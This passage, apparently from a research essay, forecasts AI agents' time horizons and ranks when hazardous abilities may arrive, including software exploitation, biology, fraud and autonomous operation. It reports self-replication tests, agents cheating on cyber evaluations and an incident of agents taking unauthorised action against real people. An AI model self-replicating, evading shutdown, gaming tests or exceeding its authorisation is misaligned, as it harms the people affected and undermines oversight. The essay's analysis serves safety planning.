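The surprisal of a step is −ln of its chance of success. A step with a 99% chance has a surprisal of about 0.01, so 100 such steps have a total surprisal of about 1 and all succeed about 37% of the time. Ududec assumes that the total grows roughly as a power of the number of steps, n, which in the simplest case gives λ × n^α. If α is 1, each step adds the same amount to the total, as in the compounding-error formula, and if α is below 1, later steps add less.

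This form suggests an answer to the puzzle. The 50% horizon is 3.1^(1/α) times the 80% horizon, whatever the value of λ, so the two horizons grow at the same rate if new models lower λ while α stays the same. A ratio between 4 and 6 corresponds to an α between about 0.6 and 0.8. If the number of steps is proportional to human time, an α below 1 means that the risk per step declines as a task goes on. In tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, the ratio is 5.5 for GPT-5 (137 and 25 minutes) and 4.6 for o3 (92 and 20 minutes).

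Ududec's full model also removed a pattern that METR's curve had left unexplained, in which certain AI models did better or worse than predicted on the same tasks. A similar pattern among tasks remained. The full model can't be used to predict dates because it doesn't determine how quickly λ falls. But a forecaster could watch the ratio between the two horizons. If it fell towards 3, dependable work on long tasks would arrive sooner than the 50% trend suggests.

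A second account treats human time as a rough count of the distinct subtasks in a task. The agent can handle most kinds of subtask but fails on a share q of them. The compounding-error formula then gives a horizon of about 0.69/q subtasks, which doubles whenever q halves.

That share may halve at regular intervals because it falls as a power of the amount of relevant practice, which laboratories have been increasing exponentially. The model then predicts a slowdown once they can't keep up that pace. If practice has grown tenfold a year while horizons doubled every four months, a drop to fourfold growth would lengthen the doubling time to about 6.6 months. At 1.5-fold growth, it would be almost two years. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how horizons respond to the amount of practice. The model also predicts that practice in software will help little with work made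 up of different subtasks, such as negotiation. That would fit the poor results on judgement, although those tasks are also harder to score.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a reason to expect growth in time horizons to speed up. Because a team can split up most long projects, even very long ones may contain few pieces that take more than a week or two. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and the horizon measured in one person's hours would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months of skilled work.

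These accounts give very different dates from the same history. A forecaster could tell them apart by comparing growth in fields where training has expanded quickly with growth in fields where it hasn't, and by measuring success on long tasks that can be divided separately from success on those that can't.

### Predicting long tasks from short tests

Long tasks take a lot of work to build and time, so a simpler test that predicted performance on them would help put dates on these predictions. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues wrote simple, automatically generated tests of skills that long tasks probably require, such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on an adaptability test modelled on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair problems. Three other tests had correlations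 above 0.8. One test of about ten steps also correlated strongly with many others that take hundreds.

Brown and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their model predicted SWE-bench scores correctly but with large error bars, and they want to test more AI models on more tasks. A small sample can easily produce a high correlation. With six AI models, for example, a measured correlation of 0.95 would be compatible with a true value from 0.60 to 0.99. Choosing the highest correlation from several tests inflates the figure further.

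Newer models also tend to be better at almost everything, so two tests can correlate strongly even if they have no skill in common. A more convincing check would compare models released at about the same time, or predict the scores of future models. Even then, the short test would predict only an agent's overall score, not which repairs it could make.

### How past forecasts turned out

Some forecasts for 2025 expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that much larger RL runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August of that year. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the fast curve in AI 2027 put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The commenter could not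 see how any model would close an eightfold gap that year.

By early 2026, forecasts were instead underestimating progress. On 14 January, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5. A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, which was more than half of the predicted growth on a logarithmic scale. It solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. On 5 March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

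METR's suite can't confirm either number, since both are above the 16 hours it can measure reliably. The nearest substitute is the conversion that Naam criticises, which put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September. At the usual ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons, the 50% horizon would be well over 100 hours. By that measure, Cotra's second guess came true months early, although agents were still far below the first guess according to the companies' internal data.

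These forecasters' errors were mostly about when agents would reach a given level rather than which kinds of task they would learn first. For example, an eight-hour horizon had seemed possible for August 2025, but agents reached it by February 2026. The broad order of tasks has held up. Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to seek out information, and agents were still lagging on work that depends on judgement in November 2026.

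But "software before judgement" is a very coarse prediction. All of these forecasts were about the time horizon, and a forecaster could have got every one right without being able to name any task agents would learn next.

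## What do the forecasts imply for the timing of dangerous capabilities?

A government preparing for dangerous AI capabilities can use cruder forecasts than an AI lab choosing its next training tasks. Officials deciding whether to protect hospital computers or biological laboratories first only need to know the rough order in which broad kinds of ability will arrive. The properties that make ordinary tasks learnable may predict that order, since a training algorithm works the same way on hazardous tasks as on any others.

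### Ranking hazardous work by learnability

The table ranks seven kinds of hazardous work by when agents are expected to be able to do them, earliest first. An agent counts as able when it succeeds in at least half of its attempts without expert help or, for laboratory work, when it can guide an untrained person to the same success rate. The ranking is based on the evidence in the earlier sections, not on a tested model, and the order of the middle rows is quite uncertain.

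| Kind of work | Can a program check it? | Can a developer simulate it? | Length for a skilled person | Success of current models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Mostly | Mostly | Hours to weeks | Often, on undefended targets |
| AI research with a measurable result | Mostly | Yes, at a high computing cost | Hours to weeks | Often |
| Planning and design in biology | Partly | Partly | Hours to weeks | Often, in separate steps |
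| Large-scale fraud and persuasion | Partly | Poorly, because people have to respond | Minutes to months | Improving in single conversations, unknown for whole campaigns |
| Sustained autonomous operation | Partly | Partly, without real opponents | Weeks or more | Often in simplified parts, unknown as a whole |
| Choosing and judging research ideas | Poorly | Poorly | Months | Rarely |
| Laboratory work in biology | Slowly | Poorly | Weeks to months | Little measured benefit to novices |

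Software attacks come first because they closely resemble the repair agent's task. A developer can copy a vulnerable program, let an agent attack the copy and then reset it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes two benchmarks whose scoring would work as a reward. In ExploitGym, the agent shows that it has taken control by reading a secret string, which would be a sparse reward. ExploitBench gives credit for up to 16 abilities on the way to full control, which would be a dense reward.

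AI research and biology each have two rows because some of their tasks are much easier to check than others. A program can measure whether an agent made training code faster, but finding out whether a research idea was worth pursuing may take months. In biology, a program can compare some designs and plans with known answers, but an experiment takes days, requires manual skill and can't be restarted instantly.

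Fraud and persuasion are harder to simulate because the result depends on how people react. A developer could use a language model to play the victim, but the agent might then learn to fool only that model. Short persuasive conversations are an exception, since models learned to write persuasively by imitating human text. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models were becoming more persuasive. There is less evidence on fraud. AISI has developed a way to measure how much models help in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, but this does not show whether an agent could run a whole campaign.

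Sustained autonomous operation means an agent keeps itself running for weeks, pays for computing and works around attempts to stop it. AISI tests simplified parts of this, such as an agent copying itself to another computer. The success rate on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though AISI saw no evidence at that time of models trying to copy themselves without instructions. The full task is harder because an agent that reveals itself may not get a second attempt.

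A 50% success rate is also too strict a threshold for some of these abilities. A fraudster who contacts a million people and deceives 0.1% of them has 1,000 victims. An attacker who can retry without being noticed may need only one success in 20. On the last section's curve, which has a slope of 0.86, an agent succeeds 5% of the time on tasks about 30 times as long as those it completes half of the time. With a four-month doubling time, the ability would become useful to such an attacker about 20 months before it reached the 50% threshold. The curve may not hold that far out, and failed attacks can alert defenders, but the adjustment is large enough to matter. It moves the forecast dates forward much more for fraud and some software attacks than for work in which one mistake ends the attempt.

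### Did software attacks arrive first?

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, faster than the eight months AISI had estimated in November 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so AISI can no longer use these tasks to measure its limit.

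AISI also has agents attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. However, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the networks have no active defenders and that agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so successes need to be checked.

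These estimates depend heavily on how much compute models can use during testing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. The trend for models from the past year was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit, which would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to about three months. Two forecasters testing the same models could therefore disagree by more than a year because one set a lower token limit.

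Epoch AI's review looked separately at finding flaws and exploiting them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing power. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and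 better judged which flaws were serious.

These results agree with the top row of the table but not with a simple rule that agents learn the most checkable skill first. Confirming that an attack works is easier than confirming that a suspicious line of code is dangerous, yet models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. Exploitation probably took longer because it requires a longer chain of correct steps. Forecasters therefore have to consider task length and the starting success rate along with checkability, even within a single field.

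A cryptographic result from July 2026 shows that checkability can help even when the work is very hard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Leiden University researchers helped design HAWK, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Experts had reviewed the method for two years. Mythos Preview found the weakness in about 60 hours of work costing about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. For a small version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had yet put HAWK into use.

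An earlier section gave guessing an encryption key as an example of a task that is easy to check but practically impossible to learn. Mythos Preview avoided guessing by finding a symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK, and it could test its ideas by computation as it worked. A forecaster who judged the task by the odds of a random guess would have missed this route. Forecasters who predict that a task is out of reach need to consider whether it has partial results that a capable model could recognise and build on.

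### Biology on the screen and in the laboratory

In AISI's tests, models first did better than people with doctorates on open-ended biology questions in early 2024, but no model completed an expert-level cyber task until 2025. Biology is still not at the top of the table because a dangerous biological project requires many decisions in the right order and success in a laboratory, as well as answers to difficult questions. AISI found that agents could retrieve the information for one common kind of genetic design but still struggled to assemble the complete design.

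AI already makes laboratory work easier to plan. In an AISI study, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol when they used a leading model instead of the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of digital tasks as novices with only the internet. The review concludes that AI so far helps mainly with digital work, and that physical skill remains a substantial barrier.

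The best test of that barrier is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted basic laboratory tasks over eight weeks with either AI or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. METR (2026) reports that this result surprised most of the experts and professional forecasters who had made predictions, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk.

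The result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. With about 76 people in each group, the percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. A trial of this size can't rule out that AI doubled the completion rate. The models also dated from mid-2025, and 40% of the participants never uploaded a picture to get help with an experiment. AISI is more worried, and believes that some of the barriers that limit risky research to trained specialists are eroding, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

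Evidence from late 2026 has not resolved this. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial had few participants, one of whom was a significant outlier, and included no laboratory work, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

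Automation could move laboratory work up the table. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a language model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. A robot that can repeat an experiment and measure the result gives an agent a way to practise and check its work. Practice would still be slower than in software, because adding processors doesn't make cells grow faster.

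### Measurable AI research ahead of judgement

Developers have begun turning AI research into training tasks. In August 2026, researchers at Inherent presented Replica, a collection of tasks in which an agent must reproduce the results of published papers. A language model grades each attempt against an automatically written list of criteria, and its grades agree with human assessments. The researchers used these grades as the reward to train Faraday, a research agent with 27 billion parameters that directs other coding agents. No simple program can judge a replication, so the researchers made this work trainable by building a better grader.

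Agents without such special training can already do much of this work. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) ran a coding agent twelve times in total on four papers. According to the summary in *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent matched all 158 targets it had extracted from the papers. However, different runs divided the same paper into different targets, and some runs produced numbers closer to the originals than others did. A paper also gives the agent a question to study and an answer to expect, which a researcher starting something new lacks.

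The models' ability to judge ideas appears to lag behind, as their designs for a new AI test in the last section suggested. There were similar signs in Anthropic's cryptography work. When a researcher asked Claude to improve on known attacks against AES, the most widely used encryption method of its type, it at first insisted this was impossible. During the work on HAWK, one copy of the model rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

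Checking the results can also take longer than producing them. Mythos Preview found its improved attack on a weakened version of AES in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to confirm because they could run it. If agents produce many results that are as hard to check as the AES attack, research may speed up less than the number of results would imply, at least until checking is automated too.

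Another reason to put AI research near the top of a government's list is that automating it can bring every other date forward. Suppose an ability is 24 months away at the current pace. If automation doubles the pace after six months, the remaining 18 months of progress take nine, and the ability arrives after 15 months. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that a change of this size is not just hypothetical. A forecaster who treats the rows of the table as independent would place all the later abilities too far in the future.

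### Abilities that come from harmless training

The ranking assumes that someone trains agents on tasks like the one in each row. But an agent may learn a hazardous task without being trained on it, because the task uses skills from ordinary work. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the agent correctly applies four general programming skills and one specialized skill. If it applies each general skill correctly 70% of the time and the specialized skill 20% of the time, it succeeds in 4.8% of attempts. If training on harmless software projects raises the figure for each general skill to 95%, the attack's success rate rises to 16%, even though the training set contains no attacks.

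By the same calculation, the agent can't succeed more than 20% of the time until its specialised skill improves, however good its general skills become. Laboratory biology may currently work this way. Better explanations help a novice only until the lack of hands-on practice becomes the main obstacle.

Transfer from ordinary training probably explains part of the progress in software attacks. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes Mythos as a general-purpose language model, not a specialised hacking system. Anthropic links its cryptographic results to the abilities that let models solve research problems in mathematics. AISI also notes that cyber horizons and METR's software horizons have grown at similar rates, with doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months. None of this proves that ordinary training was enough. Anthropic may also have trained its models on security tasks, and better pretraining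 would raise both horizons. To separate these explanations, a laboratory could train two copies of one base model, leave security tasks out of one copy's training, and compare how well the two carry out attacks.

Ordinary programming skill could matter indirectly in biology. Researchers use specialised models to predict or design biological molecules, and some developers restrict these models or remove hazardous data before training. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people get around such safeguards by modifying the specialised models or building new ones. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild such models from limited information. AISI also found that removing hazardous data works, but that further training may undo the effect. Chan and colleagues describe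 a case in which researchers used a modest amount of the excluded kind of data to restore part of what the developers had tried to leave out.

Combining systems can have a similar effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in a brief that a general agent and a biological tool may together have abilities that tests of either one alone would miss. A list of the tasks each model was trained on would not reveal these abilities.

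Skills do not transfer automatically, though, as the earlier experiments with physics problems and chained mathematics problems showed. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. A forecaster should therefore expect general training to bring some hazardous abilities forward, but cannot say which ones. The best available check is to test for the hazardous ability, either directly or with a harmless task that uses the same skills, after every large training run, including runs on tasks that seem safe.

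### When to test and when to prepare safeguards

METR distinguishes the date when a company has to start developing a safeguard from the date when the safeguard has to work reliably. Forecasts are most useful for the earlier date. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build, and forecasters see a 10% chance that the capability it guards against will arrive within five months and a 50% chance that it will arrive within a year. The company can wait six months to start if it accepts a 50% chance of being ready in time, but it should have started a month ago if it wants a 90% chance.

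Proof of danger would often take too long to get. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, occupied four people for more than a year and ran for eight weeks, during which companies released four new leading models. METR therefore suggests running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. It adds that this works only when a company can tighten the safeguards after release. A company can't do that with a model anybody can download, because it can't take the copies back.

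Forecasts can also show where a thorough test is worth its cost. Companies that buy training environments look for tasks that a model already solves 2% to 3% of the time, and testers could apply the same rule to hazardous tasks. If the success rate is 2%, a tester needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. AISI puts the cost of one long attack on a simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 149 attempts would cost about $12,700. That is little compared with the cost of a large training run, and if an attempt succeeded, the developer would know that the next run may make the ability reliable.

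Several developers have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Before a training run, a developer knows which environments it will use, how well the starting model does on tests of dangerous capabilities, and what earlier runs changed. From this, it could estimate the chance that the run will cross a threshold and schedule tests for the middle of the run rather than wait for the finished model. A short trial run would improve the estimate, although the evidence for trial runs comes from mathematics and logic puzzles.

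Defenders also need to plan for when open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, reach the abilities of closed models, usually some months later. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier on cyber tasks. In 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. After a closed model crosses a threshold, defenders therefore have perhaps half a year before a model without dependable safeguards may cross it too. Restricting access to the closed model can help defenders use that time better. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few large technology companies so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

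### How these forecasts could mislead

People outside the laboratories can't see most of the training environments, so they may not know that a company has just built a thousand tasks in a field where they think dangerous capabilities are still far off. Governments could reduce this problem by asking companies to report confidentially how many tasks they train on in each broad field, and how often the model succeeds before and after training. These reports would be useful even without individual tasks, but they wouldn't show whether training on harmless tasks had also improved dangerous capabilities, so somebody would still have to test the finished model.

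Sudden jumps are harder to deal with. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version released in April was much stronger. Both were checkpoints of the same model, so a government that tested only one version of each model could have missed the jump. If a company had planned to finish its safeguards three months before the date given by the trend, a model seven months ahead of the trend would have arrived four months before the safeguards were ready. A smooth trend can give a sensible date to start preparing, but the margin has to be as large as past jumps.

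Treating "hard to learn" as "safe for now" may be the most dangerous error. A task can be labelled hard because the test ended too early or because the model was prompted poorly. No model completed AISI's long network attack until the limit reached at least 30 million tokens. In its first runs on AES, Claude concluded that there was nothing easy to find, and a tester who had stopped there would have recorded a failure. Claude made progress after a researcher told it that such systems tend to give up on the problem and need encouragement. The label should therefore state the model, the computing limit and the number of attempts, and it should expire when a new model appears.

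Agents can also surprise their testers outside the task they were given. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Parts of autonomous operation can therefore appear during a test of something else, while the full ability still looks distant. The agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off, so the case isn't evidence of how they would behave in normal use.

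A good forecast could also help people who want to train a dangerous agent. A list of hazardous tasks that are easy to check, cheap to simulate and that a model already completes 2% of the time is close to a training plan. Broad rankings like the one in this section's table add little to what such people already know, since the success of AI in cybersecurity is public. The risk comes from the specific tasks, the success rates and above all the programs that check the results. Testers can share these privately with developers and governments and publish only the overall level for each field. They could also publish results on harmless substitutes, such as the simple tests of adaptability and persistence that Brown and colleagues used to predict scores on software repair. But a substitute helps only if it also predicts the hazardous ability, and to establish that, somebody must privately run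 the hazardous test at least a few times.
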